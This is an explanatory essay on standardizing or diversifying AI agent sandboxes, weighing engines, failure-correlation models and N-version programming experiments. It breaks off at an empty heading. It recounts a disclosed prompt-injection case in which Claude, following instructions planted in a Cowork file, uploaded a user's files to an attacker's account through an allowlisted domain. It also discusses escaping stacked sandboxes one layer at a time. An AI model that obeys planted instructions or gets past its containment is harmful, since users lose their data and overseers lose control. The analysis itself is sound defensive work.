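# Should AI Agent Sandboxes Be Standardized or Deliberately Diversified?

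## What an agent sandbox is, and what can be standardized or varied

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and software tools carry them out. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files, install packages and run shell commands, often with nobody checking each step. A sandbox is an environment that limits what the code an agent runs can read, change or contact. These limits matter because an agent can misjudge a task or follow hostile instructions planted in a file or web page (an attack called prompt injection). Without a sandbox, an agent's commands run with all the access rights of the person who started the agent.

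Suppose a company runs coding agents on five thousand laptops and servers. Its security team can install one sandbox everywhere, learn it well and patch it quickly, but then a single flaw exposes all five thousand machines. If the team installs two or three different sandboxes instead, a flaw in one exposes only the machines that rely on it, but the team has more products to configure, monitor and patch, and each product probably gets less attention from the people who look for flaws. Security engineers call a group of systems that share one design, and therefore its flaws, a monoculture.

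*How we contain Claude across products* describes three Anthropic products, each with a different kind of sandbox. The claude.ai chat service runs code on Anthropic's servers under an engine named gVisor. Claude Code, which runs on a developer's own machine, relies on rules built into macOS and Linux. Claude Cowork, for office work, runs code in a full virtual machine. Anthropic's engineers fitted each sandbox to its users, because a developer can usually judge a shell command before approving it and an office worker often can't. They do not give spreading risk as a reason, and sandboxes vary little within each product, so a flaw in gVisor would threaten every chat session that runs code.

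### The parts of a sandbox

The engine is the software that enforces the boundary between sandboxed code and the host, the machine and operating system on which the sandbox runs. An escape occurs when sandboxed code acts outside the limits set for it. Even a perfect engine would leave many decisions open, because a useful agent needs access to some things outside the sandbox. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) lists the network, credentials and a way to hand back finished work, and notes that each can also be used to do harm.

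File rules determine which of the host's files the agent can read or change. Cowork, for instance, offers folders in read-only, read-write and read-write-without-deletion modes. A symbolic link is a file that redirects to another location, so if a sandbox checks a path before following the link, the agent can reach files outside the permitted folder. Read-only access is also risky because project folders often contain passwords.

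Egress is network traffic from inside the sandbox to the outside. Egress rules are usually an allowlist of permitted internet domains, enforced by a proxy (a relay that all traffic must pass through). In one attack that an outside party disclosed to Anthropic, a malicious file in a user's Cowork folder contained instructions and the attacker's access key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. The attack did not breach the virtual machine. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers were on the allowlist, since Cowork cannot work without contacting them. Anthropic's engineers concluded that allowing a domain permits the use of every function available there, and they changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token.

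Keys and passwords are safest outside the sandbox. Anthropic's deployment guide recommends a proxy outside the sandbox that adds the key to each outgoing request, so the agent can use a service without holding the key. Ghosh's system puts a placeholder inside the sandbox, and the host replaces it with the real value only for named destinations. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI makes secrets available during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts.

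Host programs that later use the agent's output are easy to overlook. Git, the version-control program, can automatically run small scripts called hooks, for example at each commit. If an agent can write a hook into a project folder, the developer's own copy of Git may later run it outside any sandbox. Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime therefore blocks writes to the project's hook folder and to shell startup files. On Linux it builds the list of blocked paths once, at launch, so according to Anthropic's documentation the list does not cover a repository that the agent downloads during the session. Ghosh goes further and returns all work as a patch, and the host decides separately whether to apply the changes to each file. A stronger engine would not remove this problem, because a virtual machine with a writable project folder has it too.

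### Four kinds of engine

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls files, memory, devices and network connections. Ordinary programs can access these only through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, for example to open a file or start a process. Code that takes over the kernel controls the machine. The four kinds of engine differ mainly in what happens when sandboxed code makes a system call.

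The lightest kind of sandbox uses rules that the host's own operating system enforces on a process. One example is Landlock, a Linux feature described in *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026). A program lists the kinds of action it wants denied by default, such as writing files or opening connections, and adds exceptions, such as reading anything under one directory. Once it applies these rules to itself, the kernel denies the listed actions, apart from the exceptions, to the program and anything it starts afterwards. Neither can lift the restrictions, only add more. Bubblewrap, another Linux tool, gives a command a new, empty file system and adds back only the directories the command needs. Seatbelt, the macOS counterpart, is a policy that Apple's kernel enforces on a process. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found that Codex's command-line version uses Seatbelt on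 macOS, and on Linux combines Landlock with seccomp, a filter on system calls.

All of these rely on the host kernel both to handle the agent's system calls and to contain its code. Permitted calls go straight to the kernel, so the code can escape by exploiting any kernel bug those calls can reach. gVisor's developers describe such a workload as "only one system call away from host compromise". They have a rival engine to promote, but people who build on process rules also accept that their sandboxes depend on the kernel being secure. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, a sandbox based on Landlock and seccomp, treat the host kernel as trusted and put kernel vulnerabilities out of scope. In exchange, they get a start-up time of a few milliseconds, which matters when an agent runs dozens of short commands a minute.

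Containers, the second kind, package a program with the files it needs and give it a separate view of the file system, the process list and the network. Linux provides these views through a feature called namespaces. Bubblewrap also uses namespaces, so the distinction between the first two kinds is partly one of packaging. A container shares the host's kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) reports that the kernel version string returned inside a container from the sandbox product Daytona exactly matched the host's.

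gVisor takes a different route and emulates a kernel in an ordinary program on the host, which is what engineers mean by running it "in user space". The emulated kernel, known as the Sentry, intercepts every system call and handles it in its own code. If a sandboxed program requests its process number, for example, the Sentry looks the number up in its own table and returns it, and the host kernel receives no call at all. Some requests do need the host. For those the Sentry makes its own calls, from a short permitted list, and a helper process named the Gofer manages access to files. An attacker who wants to reach the host through system calls must therefore break the Sentry and then the host kernel, two programs with no code in common. The price is compatibility and some speed: a kernel feature that nobody has rewritten for the Sentry is unavailable to the agent.

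A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel, built to start quickly. The processor's virtualization features keep the guest's memory separate from the host's, and the agent's system calls go to the guest kernel. Control passes to the host only at defined points, for example when the guest uses its virtual disk. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, then does the reading or writing. Amazon built the Firecracker monitor for Lambda, its service for running customers' code on demand, and kept it small by leaving out USB, displays, sound and most other hardware. Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) reports that Firecracker has 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, a general-purpose monitor.

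Firecracker still depends on KVM, the virtualization component of the host's Linux kernel, and a flaw in KVM or Firecracker itself could let the guest escape. gVisor's *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a system safer, since the code that emulates devices can be more complex than a simple system call. Anthropic, which uses both gVisor and virtual machines, gives a similar warning in its deployment guide.

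| Kind of engine | What handles the agent's system calls | What remains shared with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Process rules (Seatbelt, Landlock, bubblewrap) | The host kernel, within the rules | The host kernel, minus blocked operations; the processor |
| Container | The host kernel, with separate views of files, processes and network | The host kernel, minus blocked operations; the processor |
| gVisor | The Sentry, an emulated kernel | The limited set of host kernel functions that the Sentry and its helper use; the processor |
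| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The guest's own kernel | KVM, the monitor and the host kernel functions it uses; the processor |

The right-hand column matters for any plan to diversify because of common-mode failure, in which several systems fail from one shared cause. Suppose the company with five thousand machines runs Linux on all of them, with ordinary containers on half and bubblewrap on the other half. It has two kinds of sandbox, but a single Linux kernel bug that can be reached from both would expose every machine. If the bubblewrap half moves to Firecracker, the shared attack surface shrinks to the processor and the part of the kernel that a microVM can still reach. gVisor's developers argue that their independent rewrite of each system call is unlikely to contain the same vulnerabilities as the host. That is plausible, but how often separately written programs fail together is an empirical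 question, which software engineers have been testing for decades.

### Five things that can be standardized

"Everyone should use the same sandbox" can mean at least five things.

Standardization can mean a common programming interface, the set of commands other software uses to start a sandbox, send it input and stop it. Containers already have one, the Open Container Initiative (OCI) specification. Because gVisor conforms to it, an administrator who uses Docker, a container tool, can move a workload from the shared host kernel to gVisor by installing gVisor and changing one option. The commands developers type stay almost the same. A company could require this interface and still use two sandbox engines that support it.

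Minimum requirements and tests could also be standardized. They specify what a sandbox must achieve and leave the method open. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* guide can be summarized as three requirements: isolate workloads, restrict the network, and protect credentials. Quite different engines could meet these, and tests can check whether they do. Ghosh's project has 13 automated end-to-end checks, including that the sandbox has no network card and that it refuses connections to the internal address from which cloud machines fetch their own credentials. The details would need to change for other engines, but the same approach would work.

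A minimum level of protection is of little use if software can fall below it unnoticed. Older Linux kernels support fewer Landlock restrictions, and Salaün recommends that programs drop whatever rules the running kernel cannot enforce, reasoning that some protection is better than none. Two machines with the same written policy can then have different protection. Wang and Zheng chose the opposite approach for Sandlock, which will not start on a kernel that lacks the features it needs.

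When people argue about one sandbox or many, they probably mean the engine. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) lists 22 sandboxes for agents. Twelve give the agent a separate kernel, seven share the host's kernel, and the rest are mixed or based on language runtimes. Product names are a poor guide to the engine, because different products can use the same one. E2B and Vercel Sandbox, two well-known hosted services, both run on Firecracker, so a customer who splits work between them still relies on a single engine.

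Configuration can be standardized or varied separately from the engine. Bubblewrap's developers state that it is not a ready-made sandbox and that its protection depends entirely on the arguments passed to it, so two companies with the same engine can have very different exposure. OpenAI (2026) sets some requirements that its own staff cannot override, such as which sandbox modes Codex may use, and varies other settings by team or environment while it tests them. A standard configuration also repeats any mistake on every machine that uses it. The allowlist gap in Cowork, which did not involve a kernel, would have been exploitable wherever the same rules applied.

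The last element is the operator, the company that runs the service and decides when to install fixes, who can log in and what to record. Anthropic offers cloud sessions in virtual machines it manages, but customers can route sessions to their own infrastructure instead. Operators that run the same engine might patch it weeks apart. If a single operator runs several engines, one stolen administrator password could expose them all.

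A sandbox can be standardized at one of these levels and varied at another, and some products already work this way. Anthropic's sandbox runtime uses one configuration file format to list permitted domains and paths, and enforces those rules with bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. The developers needed two enforcement mechanisms because the operating systems differ, but a company could choose the same arrangement on purpose.

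### Three ways to diversify

In a split fleet, different users or machines rely on different sandbox designs. A company might run gVisor on half its servers and Firecracker on the other half, so that a flaw in gVisor exposes only half the servers. But an attacker who needs only one foothold can now look for a flaw in either engine, so a split fleet limits the worst loss but may make small losses more frequent. It also takes more work to support. Some of Anthropic's business customers found that Cowork's virtual machine kept their security monitoring software from inspecting what happened inside, and a company with three engines may have to solve that kind of problem three times.

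Stacked layers put an agent behind two or more different boundaries, all of which it must pass to escape. For example, Anthropic documents running its per-command sandbox inside a container or virtual machine. gVisor is also a stack, since its Sentry runs under seccomp and namespaces in case an attacker takes it over. Stacking adds little protection unless the layers differ. Landlock lets a program apply several sets of rules and grants access to a file only if every set allows it, but a flaw in Landlock's own code could defeat all the sets together. Layers can also interfere with each other. To run Anthropic's Linux sandbox inside an unprivileged container, the user has to turn on the "enableWeakerNestedSandbox" setting.

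Artificial diversity means automatically varying copies of one program so that the same attack does not work on all of them. Most modern operating systems already do a little of this by loading parts of a program at random memory addresses each time it starts. An attack that depends on a fixed address may then succeed against one copy but crash another. This approach takes the least work of the three because developers and reviewers still have only one program to maintain and read. It does not protect against logic errors, such as an allowlist that permits uploads to an attacker's account, because these do not depend on where the proxy sits in memory.

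### The case for each policy

People who favor one standard sandbox argue that few engineers can find a subtle flaw in a kernel or a virtual machine monitor, and that these engineers will find and fix more flaws if they all study the same engine. A company with one engine can also train its staff properly, test updates once and install an urgent fix everywhere on the same day. They also argue that a company with several sandboxes often ends up with one good one and two mediocre ones. The sandboxes may also be less independent than they seem, since different teams use the same kernels and libraries and misunderstand the same difficult specifications.

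People who favor deliberate variety argue that no amount of review can show that an engine is free of flaws. If everyone uses the same engine, the next flaw exposes them all before a fix exists. A universal engine is also a better target, because an attacker who spends months on a single exploit can use it against every user. Using different designs limits the damage and leaves some machines running while engineers repair the others. This argument holds even if the designs' failures are not fully independent, as long as no single attack defeats every design and the benefit of fewer shared failures outweighs the harm from each design getting less scrutiny.

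## What probability models say about shared and separate failures

Suppose 100 organizations all run the same sandbox, and each year there is a 5% chance that an attacker finds a usable flaw in it and breaches all of them before a fix exists. The expected number of breached organizations is 5 a year, but that average combines about 19 years in 20 with no breaches and one year in which all 100 organizations are breached.

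The organizations could instead be split evenly across four designs, 25 on each, with every design having the same 5% risk, independent of the others. The expected number of breached organizations is still 5, because each organization still has a 5% chance of a breach. The chance that no design is breached during the year is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, so the chance that at least one is breached is 18.5%. In most years with a breach, only one design is affected and the other 75 organizations keep operating. Two or more designs are breached in about 1.4% of years. The chance that all four are breached is 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million.

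An organization that cares only about its own machines has no reason to prefer the second arrangement, since its risk is 5% either way. The benefit goes to whoever bears the combined loss, such as an insurer, a government or the company with five thousand machines.

Assuming equal risks is generous, though, because the four designs have to share the reviewers who used to study one. If thinner scrutiny doubles each design's yearly risk to 10%, the expected number of breaches rises to 10 and the chance of at least one breach rises to 34%. To bring that chance back down to 5%, each design's yearly risk would have to fall to about 1.3%, roughly a quarter of the single sandbox's risk under full scrutiny.

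| Arrangement | Expected breaches per year | Chance of at least one breach | Chance that all 100 fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One design at 5% | 5 | 5% | 5% |
| Four designs at 5% each | 5 | 18.5% | 6 in a million |
| Four designs at 10% each | 10 | 34% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Four designs at 1.3% each | 1.3 | 5% | 3 in 100 million |

The doubling is only an illustration. Research on debugging gives some reason to expect that splitting the reviewers four ways would raise the risk by less than a factor of four. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a law of diminishing returns, in which the faults that cause the most failures tend to surface first, so each later fix improves a program by less. The paper cites an analysis of large IBM systems in which a third of the discovered faults were so small that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000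 years. This is much less reassuring about attacks than about accidents, because an attacker who learns of such a fault can trigger it on purpose. The last reviewer may therefore matter more for a sandbox than for ordinary software.

### How harm grows with the number of breaches

Judging which arrangement in the table is better also requires a loss function, which assigns an amount of harm to each possible number of breached organizations.

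In some cases, one escape anywhere does all the damage. If all 100 organizations hold a copy of the same secret, for example, an attacker needs to reach only one of them. The relevant column is then the chance of at least one breach, which splitting raises from 5% to 18.5% even if scrutiny doesn't decline. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) describes a related problem, in which an attacker can penetrate one server in a supposedly redundant group and do damage there that corrupts the whole group. Engineers call this a series system, meaning one that fails when any single part fails. Agents that can all write to one shared code repository could form such a system, even if they run in different sandboxes.

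If harm is proportional to the number of breaches, only the expected number matters. Four designs at 5% are then as good as one, and any loss of scrutiny makes the single sandbox the better choice.

Harm can also grow faster than the number breached. A region can cope when a quarter of its hospitals lose their computers, since the others can take patients, but not when all of them do. The engineers who rebuild machines after an attack are in limited supply too. A simple model lets harm grow with the square of the number breached. The single sandbox then has an expected loss of 5% of 100², or 500 units. Four designs have an expected loss of about 144 if each carries a 5% risk, and 325 if each carries a 10% risk. The split becomes the worse choice only when each design's risk exceeds about 14%, nearly three times the original. The choice of a square is arbitrary, and a different curve would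 move that threshold, but a policy-maker who fears a simultaneous collapse can accept noticeably weaker individual designs in exchange for separation.

Whether standardized or diversified sandboxes are better therefore depends partly on what the agents can reach. The ranking can reverse between agents that share a signing key and agents that each run scheduling for one hospital.

### Why separately developed designs fail together

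The figure of 6 in a million depends entirely on the four designs failing independently. If each design's total risk stays at 5% but one percentage point of it comes from a component that all four share, such as the host's kernel, the chance of some breach falls slightly, to 16%. The chance that all 100 organizations are breached rises to 1 in 100, about 1,600 times the earlier figure. Nearly all of this catastrophic risk comes from the shared component, so improving the four separate parts would hardly reduce it.

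An inventory of components would reveal a shared kernel, but failures can be dependent in a subtler way, even when two designs share no code and their teams have never spoken. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) gave the standard account of this dependence in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They worked at a NASA research center, where engineers hoped to make flight-control software safer with N-version programming. In this method, several teams write programs from one specification, the programs run together, and the system uses the majority output. The engineers assumed that programs written separately would fail independently.

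Their model starts from an imaginary population of all the programs that teams might write for a given specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of those programs that fail on x, or equivalently the chance that a randomly developed version fails there. Later writers call θ the difficulty function. Two teams that work without contact amount to two random draws from the population. On one particular input their failures are independent, so the chance that both versions fail is θ(x) times θ(x). But nobody knows which input will come next. Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives

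E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs from one input to another. The first term on the right is the product of the two failure rates, and the second is the error from using that product alone. Variance is never negative, so in this model a pair of separately developed versions fails together at least as often as independence would predict, and more often unless every input is equally difficult.

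Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two similar coins. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. Someone picks a condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the tosses were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. They both land tails 26% of the time because they are tossed under the same condition.

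The same reasoning applies to stacked layers. Let each year bring one serious new attack technique, and let x be that technique. Most techniques trouble few designs, but some exploit a mistake that many teams make, such as mishandling symbolic links. Say that θ is 0.45 for a tenth of techniques and 0.0056 for the rest. A single layer then fails in 5% of years on average, as before. Two independent layers would both fail in 0.25% of years. In this model, they both fail in

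0.1 × 0.45² + 0.9 × 0.0056² ≈ 0.0203

or about 2% of years, eight times as often. The second layer still removes more than half the risk, just far less than multiplication would promise.

As Littlewood and colleagues explain in their review, one failure is evidence that the input is difficult. If the first layer has failed, there is a 90% chance that the year's technique is a difficult one, so the second layer's chance of failing is about 41% rather than 5%.

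A split fleet has the same problem. If the four groups of 25 face the same yearly technique, the chance that all of them fail is about 0.4%, several hundred times what it would be if they failed independently, even though no component is common to all four.

Rare failures can be strongly dependent too. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a case where every program is correct on almost 99% of inputs and no input makes more than a tenth of the programs fail. Five versions with a majority vote then fail about a hundred times less often than one version. If failures were independent, the improvement would be more than a hundred thousand times. Eckhardt and Lee had no data from which to estimate θ, the share of programs that fail on a given input, and chose a distribution that seemed reasonable to them. John Knight and Nancy Leveson soon ran an experiment with real programs and found more joint failures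 than independence would predict.

The model can also be used to estimate how much lost scrutiny would cancel the benefit of a second layer. Two independent layers beat one well-studied layer unless thinner review makes each of them more than four times as likely to fail. If the same techniques are hard for both layers to stop, the break-even point is an increase of only about 57% in each layer's risk. Doubling θ throughout, for example, gives each layer a 10% failure rate and the pair a rate of about 8%, which is worse than the single good layer's 5%. A company that builds a second sandbox by taking half the engineers off the first could plausibly pass the break-even point, but one that adds a mature engine with its own reviewers probably wouldn't.

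More testing does not automatically solve this. Popov and Littlewood, in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, model a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. Two teams that use the same test suite, for example, will remove the same easy faults and keep the same difficult ones. Software engineer Les Hatton argued in 1997 that several ordinary versions would be a better investment than one excellent version, and that this advantage would grow as the versions improved. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, checked the second claim against data from two programming experiments. The gain from combining versions rose with their reliability in one experiment and fell in the other, so a planner can't count on either trend.

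### Designs with different weak points

Eckhardt and Lee's pessimism comes from drawing both versions from the same population, so that whatever is difficult for one team is equally difficult for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, removed that restriction. In their model each version comes from its own development method, which could mean a different programming language, algorithm or testing regime, and each method has its own difficulty function. The chance that versions A and B both fail becomes

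E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Covariance replaces variance here. It is positive when inputs that are difficult for A also tend to be difficult for B, zero when there is no such tendency, and negative when A's difficult inputs tend to be easy for B. With negative covariance, A and B can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the running example, each layer still fails 5% of the time overall, and a tenth of techniques are difficult for it to stop. If the two difficult tenths are identical, joint failure is 2%, as before. If half of each tenth overlaps, it is about 1%. If they don't overlap, it is about 0.05%, a fifth of the figure for independent failures. The pair's risk therefore varies almost fortyfold while each layer's failure rate stays at 5%.

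An engineer should therefore ask how well a second layer handles the techniques that defeat the first. Two engines that rely on the host's kernel for every system call share many of their difficult inputs, while a container and a microVM share far fewer. For an upload to a permitted domain, as in the attack on Cowork, θ is close to 1 for every engine, so the useful second layer is a stricter proxy.

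A second layer's reliability matters as well as its diversity. Littlewood and colleagues point out in their review that pairing one method with a truly different one can be worse than using two versions built by the first method. For example, a hastily built second layer might fail on 30% of techniques overall, mostly ones that the first layer handles easily, but also on half of those that are difficult for the first layer. The pair then fails about 2.4% of the time, against 2% for two separately developed layers of the better kind. Conversely, two methods that are each slightly inferior can form the best pair if their weaknesses differ enough.

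Nobody can look up these covariances for real sandboxes, because estimating θ would take many separately developed engines, each tested on the same attacks, and only a handful of engines exist. Littlewood and colleagues make a similar point about safety-critical software. They also warn that the results are averages over possible pairs. An average doesn't show whether a particular pair has no flaw in common or shares a severe one.

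A buyer rarely knows whether a given product is unusually bad, and that uncertainty is itself an argument for a second layer. Littlewood and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which adding a second version only halves the average chance of failure, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. But the chance of failure that a buyer can be 99% sure of not exceeding falls tenfold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The second version mostly protects against a bad first choice in this case, because the better versions all share a few faults while the extra faults of the bad ones are scattered.

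### Stacked layers compared with voting

Much of this mathematics was developed for majority voting, which rarely suits a sandbox. Voting works when several programs compute an answer and a voter can compare the answers before the system acts on them, as with a command to an aircraft's control surface. A sandbox failure is itself an action, and once escaped code has read a password or altered the host, a later vote can't undo it. To vote on an agent's commands, an operator would also have to run each command in three sandboxes, which might send three emails or make three payments. Even correct runs would differ in details such as process numbers and timing.

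Littlewood and Strigini found that voting is comparatively rare in security generally. They mention decisions about trust as a possible use, where a majority of the parties is unlikely to be compromised. Voting could also work for a narrow yes-or-no question in a sandbox. For example, three separately written proxies could each judge whether a connection is allowed, and it would open only if at least two approved.

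With stacked layers, by contrast, an attack succeeds only if every layer fails. The nearest equivalent in safety engineering is a reactor protection system with two channels, either of which can shut the plant down. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) compares this kind of fail-safe pair with three versions that decide by majority vote. If 90% of program versions are free of faults, a random triple contains a fault-free majority 97% of the time, while a random pair contains at least one fault-free version 99% of the time. The pair is safer despite having one fewer version because it needs only one sound channel.

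The gap widens when weak points coincide. With the difficulty values from the running example, the chance of failure for each arrangement is:

| Arrangement | If failures are independent | If all layers find the same tenth of techniques difficult |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 5% | 5% |
| Two stacked layers | 0.25% | 2.0% |
| Three stacked layers | 0.013% | 0.9% |
| Majority vote of three | 0.7% | 4.3% |

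In the right-hand column, three voting versions are barely better than one. If more than half of all versions fail on some input, adding voters makes a wrong result on that input more likely, because the majority is usually wrong. Adding a third stacked layer roughly halves the risk, but would cut it twentyfold if the layers failed independently.

Diversity can make a majority vote fail more often. Suppose three attack techniques each turn up 2.5% of the time. Version A fails on the first and second, B on the second and third, and C on the first and third. Each version fails 5% of the time, as would a vote among three identical copies of it. A vote among A, B and C fails 7.5% of the time, because each technique defeats two of the three voters. A stack of A, B and C, where one working version is enough, never fails, because no technique defeats all three. Littlewood and Miller found a rule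 for allocating diversity in certain systems where one working version is enough, but for two-out-of-three voting they found no simple rule that a developer could check in practice.

Stacking layers also blocks more legitimate work, because an action must pass every layer and any one of them can refuse it by mistake. If each layer wrongly refuses one legitimate command in 1,000 and an agent runs 200 commands in a session, one layer interrupts about 18% of sessions. Two layers that refuse different commands interrupt about 33%. Complementary designs are most likely to refuse different commands, so the property that makes a pair secure can also make it frustrating to use. The agent can use only the operations that both layers support, which can rule out a debugger or a package manager that worked under either alone.

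Littlewood and Strigini describe the same drawback in intrusion detection, where software watches a network for signs of attack. If an alarm from any one detector counts, each additional detector can only increase the share of attacks caught, but it also adds false alarms, ownership costs and running time. The probability model leaves out how developers react to false refusals in a sandbox. Developers who lose a third of their sessions to a security tool are likely to look for the setting that turns it off, and a second layer protects only the staff who leave it on.

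### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Eckhardt and Lee modeled accidental failures, where inputs arrive at random, in proportions that do not depend on where the program is weak. An attacker, however, looks for the weak places. Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability still applies to attacks, though some security engineers reject it for this reason. A breach may be deliberate, they argue, but the system's owner still does not know when the next successful attack will occur or what form it will take. The attacker is also uncertain about which flaws the system contains. Probabilities for one-off events of this kind express strength of belief and may be rough, but anyone who calls a system "secure enough" has already made such a judgment implicitly.

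Their formula for two intrusion detectors is the same as Littlewood and Miller's, with x now standing for an attack and θ_A(x) for the chance that detector A misses it. But attackers control how often each x occurs. In the running example, difficult techniques made up a tenth of the total, but an attacker who knows which ones they are will use only those. A single layer then fails 45% of the time, compared with 5% with the original mix of attacks, and two layers with the same difficult techniques fail together about 20% of the time, compared with 2%.

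Complementary layers protect much better against this attacker, as long as one technique has to pass both. For any difficult technique, one of the two layers fails only 0.56% of the time, so the attacker's best choice succeeds in about 0.25% of attempts. Replacing identical weak points with separate ones cuts the risk about eightyfold against an attacker who chooses the technique, compared with almost fortyfold against random attacks.

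Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring defenses separately for each category of attack, because an average over a test mixture goes out of date as soon as attackers change the mixture. They distinguish merely separating two defenses from what they call tailored diversity, in which each layer is especially strong against whatever is most likely to get through the others. They also give a bound that doesn't assume the layers fail independently. Within any category, a pair of layers can't fail more often than the better layer does. If at least one layer is strong against each category, attackers gain little by shifting between categories. The bound's usefulness depends on how the categories are drawn. If "kernel exploits" includes both a bug that the second layer stops and one that it doesn't, attackers will use the one it doesn't stop.

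All of this assumes that a single technique must defeat both layers. Code inside a stack can often attack the layers one at a time, using one flaw to leave the inner sandbox and another to leave the outer one. The attacker can then pick the best technique against each layer, and the chance of success rises back to 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, even if the weak points don't overlap at all. Complementary design still forces the attacker to find two working exploits, but it no longer provides the eightyfold advantage. The ability to attack layers one at a time seems to be the most important difference between a stack of sandboxes and the systems the original models described.

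Netkachov, Popov and Salako (2019), in *Quantitative Evaluation of the Efficacy of Defence-in-Depth in Critical Infrastructures*, build this distinction into a simulation of a power grid. They give some protection devices two channels from different vendors, so that a device fails only when both channels are down. They then compare an attacker who is unaware of the second channel with one who knows the defenses in detail and launches enough different attacks to defeat them. The second attacker must compromise both channels, either at once or one after the other. The researchers therefore combine diversity with periodic cleaning, which restores devices whether or not anyone has noticed an intrusion. Operators of agent sandboxes can do something similar by destroying the sandbox after each task. An attacker who has broken the inner layer must then break the outer one before the task ends or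 start again, instead of having the weeks that a long-lived sandbox would allow to find the second flaw.

A successful attack can also change the difficulty function. In Popov's *Models of Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software Under Cyber-Attacks* (2017), a compromise adds failure regions, which are sets of inputs that the software used to handle correctly but now fails on. For a sandbox, this could mean that an attacker who controls the inner layer can send the outer layer requests that an ordinary agent could never have produced. Testing the outer layer with an uncompromised inner layer would miss those requests, so each layer needs to be tested on the assumption that the layer inside it is already compromised.

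The attacker's effort also matters, for both fleets and stacks. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, the machines at the top of the system that translates web addresses. If an attacker has to guess a separate, well-chosen password for each server, breaking into all 13 takes about 13 times the work of breaking into one. If they all contain the same back door, the extra work is almost nothing. In the fleet of 100 organizations, an attacker facing four unrelated designs has to search for a flaw in each, and each flaw yields only 25 victims. Some attackers will decide that 25 victims don't justify the effort, which lowers each design's risk below 5% without any improvement in its quality. How many attackers give up depends on how much effort it takes to find a flaw, which AI tools are changing.

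## Experiments with programs written separately by people

In the early 1980s, engineers were relying on separately written programs to fail independently. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and Swedish State Railways used two for signals around Gothenburg. No experiment had tested this assumption with enough programs to settle whether it was true. Knight and Leveson (1986) set out to do that in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

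In Knight and Leveson's experiment, twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read up to 100 radar points, evaluated 15 geometric conditions (for example, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius), and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The task came from an aerospace company. Knight and Leveson rewrote its specification after an earlier research team found ambiguities in its own version. The students could use any reference book but could not discuss the work with each other.

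Each finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson generated a different 200 for each program, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared their results with those of a 28th "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. Each program produced 241 true-or-false results per case, including the launch decision. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the gold program's.

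The individual programs were good. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases, and the worst failed on 9,656 cases, just under 1%. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times.

Some joint failures would happen by chance. If failures are independent, the chance that two or more versions fail on a given case is one minus the chance that none fails, minus the chance that exactly one does. With the 27 observed failure rates, that comes to about 127 cases in a million, a figure that The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) also gives. Knight and Leveson measured the gap with the statistic

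z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

where K is the number of joint failures, n the number of cases and P the chance just described. It expresses the gap in standard deviations. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level, and the result was 100.51. The formula is a rough approximation when P is this close to zero, as The Shape of Code points out, but no refinement could close a gap that large.

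The total understates the problem because many of the joint failures involved more than two versions. If the versions had failed independently, three or more would probably never have failed together in the million cases. This happened in 704 cases, and in two of those, eight versions failed at once.

Knight and Leveson's counts let us calculate average failure rates for the arrangements in the previous section. A "stacked" arrangement here succeeds if at least one version is correct.

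| Arrangement | Observed failures per million cases | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 702 | 702 |
| Majority vote of three | 37 | 1.1 |
| Two stacked versions | 13 | 0.4 |
| Three stacked versions | 1.1 | 0.0002 |

Stacking a second version cut the failure rate about 54-fold. If the versions had failed independently, the reduction would have been about 1,900-fold. Multiplying the failure rates would therefore have greatly overestimated the benefit, though it was still large.

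The correlation between failures also varied widely from pair to pair. Versions 3 and 20, from different universities, failed together 325 times, against about 2 expected if their failures were independent. Versions 6 and 22 were close to independent, failing together 15 times against about 11 expected. Version 7 failed on 71 cases, and versions 12 and 14 failed on all of them, so paying for those two as backups to version 7 would not have prevented any of its failures.

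### The mistakes behind the joint failures

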